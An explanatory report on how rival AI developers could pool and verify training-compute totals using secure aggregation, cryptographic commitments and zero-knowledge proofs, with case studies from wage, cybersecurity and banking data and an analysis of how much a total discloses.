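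The developers in such a pool would have to trust the machine's hardware, but not its owner. They would also have to trust an attestation service, which confirms that the enclave is genuine and is running the approved code. NVIDIA and Microsoft provided that service in the pilot. Anyone else could run one, but the participants would then have to trust that provider. Attackers have broken earlier enclaves, for example by measuring how a chip behaves as it runs or by deliberately causing faults in it. A rival state would also have little reason to trust an American company's assurance that an American chip is sound.

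A multi-party protocol suits rivals better, because A can protect its own figure by refusing to collude. It also needs no special hardware, and Bluemke and colleagues note that it takes less computation, though more messages, than homomorphic encryption, which performs the calculation directly on encrypted data. Bestavros and colleagues acknowledge that whoever supplies the software could alter it to leak secrets, and they rely partly on the supplier's concern for its reputation to prevent this. AI developers, however, have enough engineers to write or audit their own copy. Participants can also sabotage the calculation. In Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, a participant can send malformed messages until the run fails, and identifying the saboteur is left to future research. A developer that expected an embarrassing total might do this to keep it from being computed.

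Whether to use a protocol probably depends on who the verifier is. If five American developers report to an American regulator that can already legally inspect their records, the regulator may as well collect the figures and add them up. A protocol is more useful when the parties can't agree on anyone to see the figures, as with developers in rival countries, or when nobody has the legal right to see them.

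### Boston's wage data

Organisations outside AI have used these methods on confidential data. In Boston, employers signed a compact with the city to help close gender and racial pay gaps, but the plan stalled because they wouldn't hand over their payroll data. Boston University solved the problem by building a website that used a form of secret sharing. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, report that it ran successfully in 2015, 2016 and 2017. In 2017 it combined data from 114 companies with 166,705 employees, roughly 16% of the Greater Boston workforce.

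Each company filled in something like a spreadsheet, with total earnings broken down by gender, ethnicity and job level. The browser then added a random number, called a mask, to each figure. A company with a figure of 40 and a mask of 700 would send 740 to the university's server. It would also send the 700, encrypted so that only the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which led the study, could read it. The company could then go offline. The server added up the masked figures, the Council worked out the total of the masks, and subtracting the total of the masks from the masked total gave the true total.

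The results showed a larger gender gap than the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had estimated. For every dollar a white man earned, white women earned 75 cents, Asian women 71, Black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. The project has continued, and Boston University's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) reported a 30% fall in the gender wage gap. The signatories change over time, so some of that fall could come from a different mix of employers.

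The scheme's privacy depended on the university and the Council not sharing their data with each other, because together they could work out each company's figures. This was a fairly safe assumption in Boston, where holding individual payrolls would have exposed the Council to lawsuits. It would be a poor assumption for AI, because a regulator, and even more so a rival state, might be very interested in A's figure. Each developer in an AI pool should therefore keep one piece of its own figure, as in the example with A, B and C, so that no two outsiders can reconstruct it.

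Nobody at the university or the Council could check the submissions for mistakes. Lapets and colleagues warn that one company's error affects the overall result and is often impossible to undo. The designers mainly tried to prevent errors by using a familiar layout and giving plenty of help to the people filling it in. They also let companies replace an incorrect entry by submitting again, but that works only if the company notices its own mistake. If A typed 400 instead of 40, the total for A, B and C would be 445 instead of 85, and everyone would suspect an error without knowing whose it was. A smaller error, such as C typing 25 instead of 20, would go unnoticed.

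The same software ran into a worse problem in March 2018, when nine companies used it to pool their spending on local minority-owned businesses. The system accepted numbers only up to about 4.3 billion, and one company's figure was larger. Halfway through the collection, the team fixed this by rebuilding all the pieces for a larger modulus, without unmasking any of them. In the process it learned that the company's figure exceeded 4.3 billion, which anyone could have inferred from its published earnings. A group can therefore fix a technical fault like this without giving up secrecy, but the repair would not have helped with a wrong number below the limit.

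### Cyber losses and bank loans

A study at MIT comes closer to the situation of AI developers, because it involved a handful of large companies with embarrassing information, in this case about cyberattacks they had suffered. Companies rarely share such details. According to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, they also often refused to give the data to a trusted third party, because that party could be hacked or could disclose the data by accident. The MIT system, SCRAM, computed on the companies' encrypted data without decrypting it. Unlocking the result, and only the result, required every company's secret key, so any one of them could have prevented its release.

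MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports seven companies, with an average of 50,000 employees, and 50 security incidents, though the abstract of the paper, *SCRAM* by de Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020), gives six companies and 49 incidents. Three kinds of failure each accounted for more than $1 million in total losses: poor protection against malware, traffic through unauthorised network ports, and poor management of security logs. Every company said it already blocked unauthorised ports. Some of those blocks evidently didn't work, but the researchers couldn't see individual records, so they couldn't ask a particular company why.

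The researchers hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies, enough to put a dollar figure on the risk of each type of failure. The small group also caused a privacy problem that the encryption could not solve. Magrefty's later MIT thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, used linear programming (a way of finding which inputs could fit a set of known results) to show that the published aggregates revealed sensitive information about individual participants.

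The third case, on bank risk, is a proposal rather than a deployed system. In the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators had no early warning of how much risk the industry as a whole had built up. Before 2010, even a firm as important as Lehman Brothers did not have to report its leverage (how much it had borrowed relative to its own capital). After the crisis, Abbe and colleagues proposed that banks compute industry totals themselves with a version of pairwise masking, in which each pair of banks exchanges two random numbers, one in each direction.

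Abbe and colleagues demonstrated it with quarterly real-estate loans at Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. The masked series look like noise, but they add up exactly to the three banks' combined loans. The loan figures were already public and the banks did not take part, so the exercise tested the arithmetic but not whether anyone would use it. Abbe and colleagues expected the industry to adopt such methods voluntarily because they cost so little. They also thought the methods could help regulators in different countries work together, which is the use most like sharing a compute total between rival states. Fifteen years later, *Applications of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Financial Services* (2026) describes how banks can use the same kind of techniques to calculate joint measures of risk, such as how much their combined portfolios might lose.

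Abbe and colleagues concede that their protocol cannot guarantee truthful inputs, and they would keep the usual inspections and penalties. But they argue that banks would have less reason to lie, because a bank hides its figures mostly to protect its secrets, which the protocol already protects. That argument is plausible for a total that only informs people, but much weaker under a compute cap, where a developer might lie to escape the limit rather than to protect a secret.

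## How would a verifier know that the figures going in are true?

Secure aggregation adds up the figures it is given, whether or not they are true. It also hides the individual figures, so nobody can spot one that looks odd and ask about it. This made typing errors hard to catch in Boston's wage study.

Cryptography helps by separating the checking from the adding. Someone checks each figure at its source, the developer seals it so that it can't be changed afterwards, and the verifier adds up the sealed figures. Cryptographers have known for decades how to do the sealing and adding. The checking is much harder, and no method available today is likely to satisfy a rival state that suspects cheating.

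### Sealed figures that add up

The seal is a Pedersen commitment, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, who described it in 1991. A developer takes its figure x, picks a random number r, and publishes

C = g^x h^r

Here g and h are two public numbers that everyone uses. After each multiplication, everyone divides by an agreed prime and keeps only the remainder. Real systems need enormous numbers, but a small example with the prime 23, g = 2 and h = 3 shows how it works. Suppose one developer's figure is 3 and its random number is 5. It computes 2^3 = 8 and 3^5 = 243, which leaves a remainder of 13. It then multiplies 8 by 13 to get 104, and publishes the remainder, 12. Another developer, with the figure 4 and the random number 3, multiplies 2^4 = 16 by 3^3 = 27 to get 432, and publishes the remainder, 18.

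The verifier multiplies 12 by 18 to get 216, which leaves a remainder of 9. The developers then reveal that their figures add up to 7 and their random numbers to 8. The verifier calculates 2^7 × 3^8, which also leaves a remainder of 9, and accepts the total. The two results match because exponents add when you multiply, so (2^3 × 3^5) × (2^4 × 3^3) = 2^7 × 3^8.

With five developers, the whole procedure has three steps:

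1. A checker confirms each developer's figure locally and signs the commitment to it. The checker could be an inspector, a trusted machine or a zero-knowledge proof.
2. The verifier multiplies the five signed commitments, which gives a commitment to the total of 100.
3. The developers use secure addition twice, once for their figures and once for their random numbers. They announce only the two sums, which the verifier compares with the product.

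No developer should reveal its own random number. Anyone who knew A's could try x = 1, x = 2 and so on, and would find A's figure on the fortieth try. Without the random number, even a computer with unlimited power could not work out the figure, because every possible figure fits with some random number. In the toy example, the 12 fits the figure 3 with the random number 5, but it also fits the figure 4 with the random number 9.

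To swap its 3 for a 4 later, a developer would have to find the 9, which requires knowing which power of g equals h. In the toy example, anyone can work out that 2^8 leaves a remainder of 3. With numbers of realistic size, no known method would finish in a useful time on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could do it, which would let a developer fake a total but still wouldn't reveal anyone's old figures.

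This ties the total to the checked inputs. Suppose the checker signs A's commitment to 40, and A then enters 20 into the secure addition. The developers announce 80, but the product of the commitments is a commitment to 100. To make them match, A would need a false random number that makes up for the missing 20, and finding one is the same hard problem. The group must also choose g and h so that nobody can know the link between them in advance, which rival states would have good reason to insist on. One way is to derive h from a published text with a standard scrambling function.

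If the comparison fails, the verifier knows that somebody entered a wrong number but not who. Developers that use secret sharing can fix this by publishing a commitment to each random piece as well. Anyone can then check each developer's pieces against its signed commitment, and each announced column sum against the commitments in that column, without learning any of the figures.

### Ruling out absurd figures

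In arithmetic with remainders, a negative number looks the same as a very large one, so if the local check is weak, A could seal −20 instead of 40 and lower the total from 100 to 40. A range proof prevents this by showing that a sealed number lies between two limits, without revealing the number.

The simplest range proof uses binary digits. A's 40 is 0101000 in binary, or 32 + 8. A commits separately to each of the seven digits and proves in zero knowledge that each one is either 0 or 1. The verifier raises the first digit's commitment to the 64th power, the next to the 32nd, and so on, then multiplies the results. If A has chosen its random numbers to fit, the product equals A's original commitment. Seven binary digits can only represent numbers from 0 to 127, so A's figure must lie in that range. If A typed 400 by mistake, its range proof would fail and the verifier would know whose entry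 to question, but a wrong figure within the range would still pass.

Commitments can also restore some of the plausibility checks that secrecy removes. Suppose A sealed 15 last year and 40 this year. The verifier raises last year's commitment to the fourth power and divides the result by this year's, which gives a commitment to 4 × 15 − 40 = 20. If A proves that this number isn't negative, it shows, without revealing either figure, that its compute at most quadrupled. The same method could show that A's figure doesn't exceed what its declared chips could deliver. The limits have to be generous, though, because an honest developer whose compute grew fivefold would fail the test, and everyone would learn that its compute had more than quadrupled.

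zkLedger, a system for auditing banks that MIT researchers published in 2018, uses this kind of arithmetic. Its table has a row for each transaction and a column for each bank, and every cell holds a commitment to an amount. If one bank transfers 10 million to another, the amounts in that row are −10 million, +10 million and zero for every other bank. Nobody outside the deal can read the amounts, but anyone can multiply the commitments together and confirm that the amounts add up to zero. An auditor who wants to know how much of an asset a bank holds multiplies the commitments in that bank's column, and the bank opens only the sum. Because every row has an entry for every bank, a bank can't secretly leave out a transaction.

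An auditor could total five developers' compute in the same way, but someone would also have to check what happened in the data centre, because a training run uses compute whether or not anyone records it. zkLedger needs no such check because its transfers take place in the ledger itself, so a transfer that isn't in the ledger hasn't happened.

### Checking a figure at the data centre

Three proposals describe how a verifier might check the figures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes compute accounting, which compares what a developer declares with physical measurements of its chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (June 2026), sets out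 a way for a developer to prove how it trained a model while keeping the model secret. All three are designed to check a single developer or state, so they would need to be adapted for a pool.

| Method | What it relies on | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Meters that nobody can bypass, and a good estimate of how efficiently the chips ran | Up to one sensor per chip, or millions of devices | Cheats could probably get around it until research advances |
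| Mutually verified data centre | Both sides trusting the same building, machines and code | Major investment in hardware and installation | Not available now, but feasible with a few years of serious effort |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Exactly repeatable calculations, and independent devices on the network cables | An estimated 2–10% of the cost of training | A proof of concept in about three years, with thirteen open problems |

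In compute accounting, an organisation first declares, separately, which large AI clusters it owns and how it uses them. Sensors then record measurements such as how much power the chips draw. The verifier estimates how many operations the chips could have performed and checks whether the declared work accounts for nearly all of them. The verifier can rerun random segments of a training run on secured machines to confirm that the declared work is real.

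The estimate is the weak point, because chips never reach their theoretical maximum. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that training commonly achieves around 50% of it. Suppose A's chips could perform 80 units at full efficiency and A declares 40. If the verifier assumes that A could have reached 60%, it expects 48 and finds 8 unexplained, even though A is honest. If it assumes 50% and A secretly reached 60%, A can hide 8. The measurement error for the largest developer in a pool can therefore exceed the smallest developer's entire figure, which here is E's 5.

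The paper proposes basing the estimate on what is achievable in practice and helping developers reach that level, possibly with compensation. It also describes a subtler way to under-report work. Suppose one server can perform 100 operations on job X or 200 on job Y in the same time, while another can perform 200 on X or 100 on Y. A developer could claim that each server did the job it is worse at, for a total of 200 operations, when each did the job it is better at, for a total of 400. The verifier can counter this by rejecting any declaration that assigns work so inefficiently.

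Finer measurements would shrink these errors but cost more. A few ordinary electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole data centre, but the verifier would then have to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip precisely could mean redesigning the servers. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.

Employees could help much sooner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting staff view the declarations about their own work on a supervised computer. The verifier can take a cryptographic fingerprint from that computer to confirm that the developer made the same declaration elsewhere. In a pool, someone from A's compute planning team could confirm that the number behind A's commitment matches the company's own records. A large lie might require many people to keep quiet. OpenAI, for example,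 listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. Still, a developer could share the real figure with only a few loyal employees, and its government might help.

### A shared data centre or a mathematical proof

A mutually verified data centre could check every developer's figure. Developer A would send in its encrypted logs, and the machines would calculate its figure of 40 and release only a signed commitment to it. The same machines could also add up all five figures, which would make the commitments unnecessary, but the security of every developer's records would then depend on one site.

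Harack and colleagues designed their scheme to work under four pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms may improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and future treaties may have to cover even that work. They judge that, under these conditions, states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. States would probably not make that effort just to obtain a total, but if they built the system for a broader agreement, producing a trustworthy total would take little extra work.

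Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to avoid special chips, which they expect to take six to ten years to develop. In their scheme, a developer publishes cryptographic fingerprints of its training plan, its data and the model's initial weights before training starts. It then publishes fingerprints of intermediate results at every step, while separate devices fingerprint the messages passing between servers. An auditor picks some steps at random, and the developer proves in zero knowledge that the agreed plan produced those results. Each proof also includes a running count of operations and shows that the count is still below a limit the developer fixed in advance.

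Earlier estimates suggested that zero-knowledge proofs could make training about 500,000 times more expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reduce the cost mainly by checking a random sample of calculations instead of redoing all of them. They expect their method to add $2–10 million to the cost of a $100 million training run. Most of that pays for making the calculations exactly repeatable, which slowed a small test model by 1.6–8.2% on eight chips. They measured that slowdown, but much of the rest of the added cost is an estimate.

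Proving only the amount of compute should be cheaper than proving everything about a run, at an estimated $15,000–25,000, because the ways to understate compute leave obvious traces. If the model is wider than declared, its weights don't fit the declared shape, and if the developer trains for extra steps, the network devices record extra traffic. If the developer secretly doubles the training data, each random check has an even chance of hitting undeclared data, so seven checks expose it more than 99% of the time. If it adds only 10%, the same confidence takes 49 checks.

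The scheme in its present form would leak too much for a pool, because both the limit and the running count are public. The proof would have to output a commitment to the final count instead of the count itself. That looks feasible, because the proofs already work with sealed values. But the design also makes the number of training steps public, and rivals could use that to estimate A's compute, so a pool would have to keep much of the transcript private between A and its auditor.

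The larger limitation is that the scheme covers only dense pre-training, where every part of the model processes every piece of text. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts at a time, or reinforcement learning, or runs spread over several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models increasingly depend on the first two. They also say nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation by which a model learns from its errors, for a model with even a million parameters. If that proves impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

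### Compute counted twice, or by nobody

The total can be wrong even if every local check works. Suppose A used 40 units, 10 of them on chips rented from B, and B used 25 units itself.

| Counting rule | A reports | B reports | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts the compute it used | 40 | 25 | 100 |
| Everyone counts what ran on its own chips | 30 | 35 | 100 |
| A counts use, B counts its own chips | 40 | 35 | 110 |
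| A counts its own chips, B counts use | 30 | 25 | 90 |

Each report in the last two rows is accurate under its own rule, so a checker who visited only A or only B would find nothing wrong. Renting on this scale is normal. OpenAI, for instance, trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's infrastructure.

The group could adapt zkLedger's rows for this. Each member first seals the compute that ran on its own chips, and these figures total 100. A and B then jointly sign a row with +10 for A and −10 for B. The row adds up to zero, so it can't change the total, but it turns A's sealed 30 into 40 and B's 35 into 25. If a cloud company outside the pool owns the rented chips, it has to sign too, or the total will be missing those 10 units from the start.

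Cryptocurrency exchanges face a similar problem when they prove that they can repay their customers. One exchange could lend coins to another for the day of the audit, and both could claim them. Provisions, a 2015 cryptographic protocol, lets an exchange prove its solvency without revealing its holdings, and an extension to it detects shared coins. Each exchange publishes a scrambled tag for every secret key that controls coins it claims. The same key always produces the same tag, so if two exchanges claim the same coin, they publish matching tags.

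AI developers could do the same with chips, publishing a tag for each chip in each month they count it. The tag would need to come from a secret key inside the chip. If it came from the serial number, rivals could calculate the tags for all likely serial numbers and work out who has which chips. Even with secret keys, the length of a developer's list would show how many chips it has, so the developers should shuffle their tags into a single list before anyone sees them.

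Duplicates are less of a worry under a compute cap, however. An exchange wants its reserves to look large, whereas a developer under a cap wants its compute to look small. A and B would be more likely to both omit the rented 10 units than to both count them. The debt side of a solvency proof is a closer comparison, because an exchange also wants its debts to look small. Some solvency proofs let each customer check that the exchange has included their balance, and a customer has good reason to complain if it's missing. A has no reason to complain if B leaves out the rented compute, since a low total benefits them both.

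Undeclared compute is even harder to verify, because no calculation on the submitted figures can reveal it. A developer might run a secret job on a known cluster, which compute accounting addresses, or use a hidden cluster. For hidden clusters, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes tracing AI chips from the factory until their destruction and inspecting random samples. Tracing chips already sold would be difficult.

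That paper deals only with thousands of chips running for months. It warns that a small violation on a known cluster and another on a hidden one could add up to a large one, and suggests setting the thresholds lower, for example at half the level that matters. Pooling makes the problem worse because omissions also add up across developers. If each of five developers breaks no rule but leaves out 4 units that fall below the threshold, the total is short by 20, or a fifth of the true figure.

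Here, though, the verifier can check a national total against outside evidence. Harack and colleagues note that states can already get a rough picture of each other's activity on their own, for example by watching investment in computing and power supply. Such evidence may be too crude to estimate the compute of one company that rents chips in several places, but it could show that a country whose developers declare 100 units must have used about 200. It would probably not reveal that they had left out only 10.

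### Developers that count different things

Developers can also disagree honestly about what counts as an operation. To save memory during training, a developer may calculate some intermediate results twice. The repeats appear in a count of the operations the chips performed, but not in a count of those the model mathematically required. If the repeats add a quarter to A's work, A could report either 40 or 50, making the group's total 100 or 110.

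Reinforcement learning raises a similar question. A model generates answers, receives scores for them, and learns from the scores. The developer could count the generation as part of training or as ordinary use of the model. If D counts it as training and C doesn't, D may report more training compute for the same work. This difference could decide whether the group complied with a cap, but it matters less for tracking growth, as long as each developer keeps the same definition from year to year.

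Local checkers who follow different manuals would make this worse, but a common program would help. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' scheme, one public program checks every model, and only the private description of the training differs. If the same program also calculated every developer's count, C and D could not apply different rules. The group would still have to agree on the rules in advance, and each member would know which definition made its own figure look smallest.

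### Are totals too coarse to be useful?

Even if the developers solve all these problems and the total is exactly right, it may reveal little. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya expects that checking only coarse properties, such as a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and everyday use, would not be enough to stop a state from developing or deploying AI in secret.

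Cankaya's examples are rules that the United States and China might agree on. Developers would keep their models' written reasoning open to monitoring, report AI systems during and after training, deploy only approved systems, and block forbidden uses such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. A verifier can learn very little from a model's training FLOP about whether a developer follows these rules. A developer could train a model within the agreed limit and then use it to commit fraud. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that can identify each pass of data through a model. The developer would keep the evidence, give the verifier only fingerprints of it, and reveal random samples on request.

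He doesn't discuss totals across several developers, but for those four rules his objection applies to them even more strongly. Anyone who knows the five developers' separate figures can add them up, so the total can't contain any information that the separate figures lack. If the five figures can't show whether C deployed an unapproved model, their total of 100 can't either.

The objection is much weaker when the rule concerns the total itself. If two countries each agree to stay below 120 units a year, a verified total of 100 is what they need to know. But Cankaya's worry about secret work still matters, because a developer that hides a training run makes the total false. To trust the total, the verifier would need some of the detailed evidence he describes.

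Local checks also deter cheating most, because a failed check points to one developer, while a suspicious total could implicate any of five. Cankaya argues that a state will not cheat if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds what it expects to gain. The deterrent weakens if the developer can blame a malfunction. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 silent hardware errors in one large training run, each of which can look like tampering. Cankaya proposes that the parties test for typical false alarms beforehand and agree on how to investigate the rest.

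Developers could also pool the results of detailed checks instead of a coarse quantity like FLOP. Each developer could undergo a local check of whether it deployed only approved models, then seal a 1 if it passed and a 0 if it failed. The verifier would multiply the five commitments and learn, for example, that four developers had passed. That count would be as informative about the approval rule as the local checks behind it, so Cankaya's objection applies to measuring FLOP when the rule is about something else, not to adding up answers across developers.

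## How much does a total reveal when only a few developers stand behind it?

If only two developers pool their figures, each can subtract its own from the total and learn the other's exactly. In a larger group, all the developers but one can collude to learn the remaining developer's figure in the same way.

Smaller coalitions can also estimate a developer's figure closely. In the running example, B, C and D together know that A and E used 45 units combined, so A's figure can't be more than 45, only 12.5% above the true 40. If the three also know that E is a small company that used between 2 and 8 units, they can place A between 37 and 43.

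One party that serves several contributors can have the same knowledge as a coalition of them, without any conspiracy. In the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a manual for statistical offices, the chapter *Magnitude tabular data* gives the example of a financial adviser who works for three of the four mining companies in a region and can deduce the fourth's turnover from the published total. In AI, a cloud company could be in that position. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A cloud company that serves several members of a pool already knows part of what each of them will enter. Google also has its own AI developer, Google DeepMind, which might have an interest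 in learning the rest.

### How far a total narrows a guess

Even without a coalition, a total improves everyone's guesses. Suppose each developer starts with an estimate of every rival's figure, and the errors in these estimates are independent, follow a bell curve and have the same variance (the average squared error). A developer that learns the total can subtract its own figure to get the exact sum of its rivals' figures. In a group of n developers, this reduces the variance of its estimate for each rival by a fraction of 1/(n − 1).

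To see why, suppose each rival's figure has variance σ². The variances of independent figures add, so the sum of the n − 1 rivals' figures has variance (n − 1)σ². Each rival contributes 1/(n − 1) of that total, and learning the sum reduces the variance of that rival's figure by the same fraction. The table shows how this changes a typical error (the square root of the variance) that was 10 units beforehand.

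| Developers in the pool | Variance removed | Typical error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 7.1 |
| 5 | 25% | 8.7 |
| 10 | 11% | 9.4 |

Such a pool could probably include at most about ten developers. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international governance of frontier AI can focus on the 5–10 biggest companies, because hardly anyone else can afford the training runs.

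In practice developers know more about some rivals than others. If developer i's variance about rival j is σ_j², the share that the total removes is

σ_j² / (sum of σ_k² over all of i's rivals)

A total exposes each rival in proportion to that rival's share of the uncertainty. Suppose developer B's estimates are typically off by 12 units for A and by 4 each for C, D and E. The variances are then 144 for A and 16 for each of the others, or 192 altogether. Learning the total removes 75% of B's variance about A, and B's typical error falls from 12 to 6. For each of the others, it removes only 8% of the variance, and the typical error falls from 4 to 3.8.

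For this reason, the largest developer is often the most exposed. If outsiders can estimate any company's compute to within about 20%, they could be off by about 8 units for A but only about 1 for E. But a smaller developer can be more exposed if outsiders know very little about it.

### What outsiders already know

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the total computing capacity that five developers used at the end of 2025, not just for training but also for research and serving customers. Measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million.

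Suppose the five companies published their exact total, and OpenAI knew nothing about its rivals beyond Epoch's estimates. Treating Epoch's ranges as bell curves gives a rough idea of what OpenAI would learn.

| Rival | Epoch's 90% range, in thousands of H100s | Variance removed | Width of the range before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1,008–2,549 | 56% | 1,541 → 1,020 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 606–1,638 | 25% | 1,032 → 893 |
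| Anthropic | 842–1,717 | 18% | 875 → 792 |
| SpaceXAI | 551–700 | 0.5% | 149 → 149 |

Google DeepMind would lose by far the most, although Epoch's median estimate puts it slightly behind OpenAI in size. Outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other businesses, so most of the uncertainty in the total comes from DeepMind. The calculation assumes the errors are independent, which isn't quite right. Chips that Google rents to Anthropic are not available to DeepMind, so an underestimate for one may go with an overestimate for the other.

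SpaceXAI would lose almost nothing by joining the pool, because outsiders already know so much about it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* mentions how much is known about its Colossus data centres. For the same reason, a pool of five that includes SpaceXAI would protect the other four only about as well as a pool without it.

When one developer publishes its own figure, outsiders can infer more about the others from the total. OpenAI has already disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If it also published its exact chip capacity, an outsider who learned the total could remove 56% of the variance in their estimate of DeepMind's capacity, instead of 47%. *Magnitude tabular data* describes an extreme case, in which 99 of 100 companies are listed on the stock market and have to publish their figures. Anyone who knows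 the total can then subtract those 99 figures to find the last one.

### What the Boston wage study could have leaked

In *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022) measured how much information leaks from a calculation like Boston's wage study. The wage study's designers had recommended at least five contributors but hadn't calculated how much protection this would give.

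Baccarini and colleagues divide the participants into attackers, targets and spectators, whose figures help to hide the targets. They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. Losing one bit is like cutting the range of plausible values in half. If everyone's figure follows the same bell curve, the loss is

½ log₂((t + n) / n)

where t is the number of targets and n is the number of spectators. When B tries to learn about A in a pool of five, there is one target and there are three spectators, so A loses ½ log₂(4/3), or about 0.21 bits. This is the same result as the 25% cut in variance, in different units. If B and C collude, the loss rises to 0.29 bits, and if D joins them, to half a bit. If E joins as well, no spectators are left and A loses everything.

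Baccarini and colleagues repeated the calculation with three other distributions, including one fitted to real salaries. With four or more spectators, all four distributions gave nearly the same answer. For salaries, five spectators kept the loss below 5% of the target's initial entropy, and keeping it to 1% required 24. They conclude that a total discloses little even with a few participants. In a pool of five developers, if one tries to learn another's value, only three spectators remain, and the loss by the same measure would be about 7%.

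That percentage depends on how much uncertainty there was to begin with. When Baccarini and colleagues used a much wider bell curve, 3 and 13 spectators were enough to meet the same two targets. For a continuous quantity, the percentage also depends on the units. Measuring compute in units a thousand times smaller would add about 10 bits to the initial entropy and shrink the percentage, although rivals would learn as much as before, so the absolute loss in bits is a better guide. The study also assumes that everyone's figure comes from the same distribution, which fits salaries better than a group with one developer at 40 and another at 5.

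B can't learn any more about A by entering a false figure, because B subtracts whatever it entered from the total. Baccarini and colleagues also found that figures at either end of the possible range lose more secrecy than those in the middle, which disadvantages both A and E.

The leak to an outsider such as a regulator is slightly smaller. A calculation in *On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction* (2026) applies to any secret sum whose inputs are equally likely to be anywhere in a fixed range. An outsider who sees the total learns 0.72 bits about each input when there are two participants, 0.32 when there are three, 0.16 with five and 0.08 with ten.

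These are all averages, and an unusual total can reveal much more. If five developers can each have at most 50 units and their total is 245, each must have at least 45.

### Tests that statistical offices use

Statistical offices have to decide whether a published total would reveal too much about a single company. *Magnitude tabular data* describes the common tests for this. The table applies them to the running example and to a much more uneven pool of 80, 15, 3, 1 and 1.

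| Test | A total is unsafe if | 40, 25, 20, 10, 5 | 80, 15, 3, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size | it covers fewer than 3 companies | Safe | Safe |
| Dominance, one company | the largest has more than 90% of it | Safe (40%) | Safe (80%) |
| Dominance, two companies | the two largest have more than 87% of it | Safe (65%) | Unsafe (95%) |
| p% rule, with p = 15 | the rest, without the two largest, is less than 15% of the largest | Safe (35 against 6) | Unsafe (5 against 12) |

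The p% rule assumes that the second-largest company is trying to work out the largest company's figure. In the running example, B subtracts its 25 from the total and learns that A has at most 75, a limit 87.5% above A's true figure. In the uneven pool, B subtracts its 15 and learns that the leader has at most 85. This limit is only 6% above the true figure, so B has a very good estimate.

The minimum group size and the one-company dominance test both miss this, because neither takes account of what B knows. The two-company test catches it but sometimes blocks harmless totals as well, so *Magnitude tabular data* recommends the p% rule. (Competition law raises a separate question about how large a group must be.)

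The running example passes only if the developers don't collude. To allow for a coalition, the p% rule also leaves out the other coalition members' figures. If B, C and D collude, only E's 5 units hide A's figure, and 5 is less than 15% of A's 40, so the total is unsafe. Developers with a common owner pose the same risk, and the handbook tells statistical offices to treat them as a single company.

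The handbook also extends the rule to cover outside knowledge. Suppose B can estimate the combined compute of C, D and E to within 15% before it sees the total. They have 35 units, so B can subtract its own figure and this estimate from 100 to get A's figure to within 5.25 units, or 13%. The total passed the original rule comfortably but fails the extended one. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) criticises the usual practice of withholding unsafe figures because it protects only against a weak attacker with no outside data.

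These tests would be harder for a developer pool to run than for a statistical office, because somebody has to know the individual figures to apply them. The group could avoid this only by using a more complicated protocol that compares the figures while they stay hidden. A pass or fail result also reveals a little about the figures, and *McFIL* (2023) shows how repeated yes-or-no answers can narrow down a secret input. The value of p can reveal something too, so the handbook requires keeping it confidential, but developers that negotiate the rule themselves would all know it. If B knew that the running example had passed with p = 15, it could lower its upper limit for A from 75 to about 65.

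One solution for an uneven pool is to ask the leader's permission to publish, though this gives the leader a veto over the total. The handbook lets a company waive its protection, and the test then applies to the largest company that hasn't waived it. If the leader with 80 units agrees, the test applies to B's 15 units, and the total passes because the remaining 5 units are more than 15% of B's.

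### When a developer joins or leaves

Two totals that are safe separately can reveal one developer's figure when someone compares them. If the group publishes a total of 100 for all five developers and 95 for the same year without developer E, anyone can see that E used 5. Baccarini and colleagues find that a second calculation without the target, and with no new participants, reveals the target's figure completely.

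This could easily happen by accident. If D reports late, and the group publishes a provisional total of 90 and corrects it to 100 a week later, the difference of 10 is D's figure. The group should wait until everyone has reported. Breakdowns create the same risk. If the group publishes 100 for everyone and 75 for the four developers in one country, it also reveals the figure for B, the only developer in the other country. Statistical offices deal with this by withholding additional figures until nobody can work out a single company's figure by subtraction.

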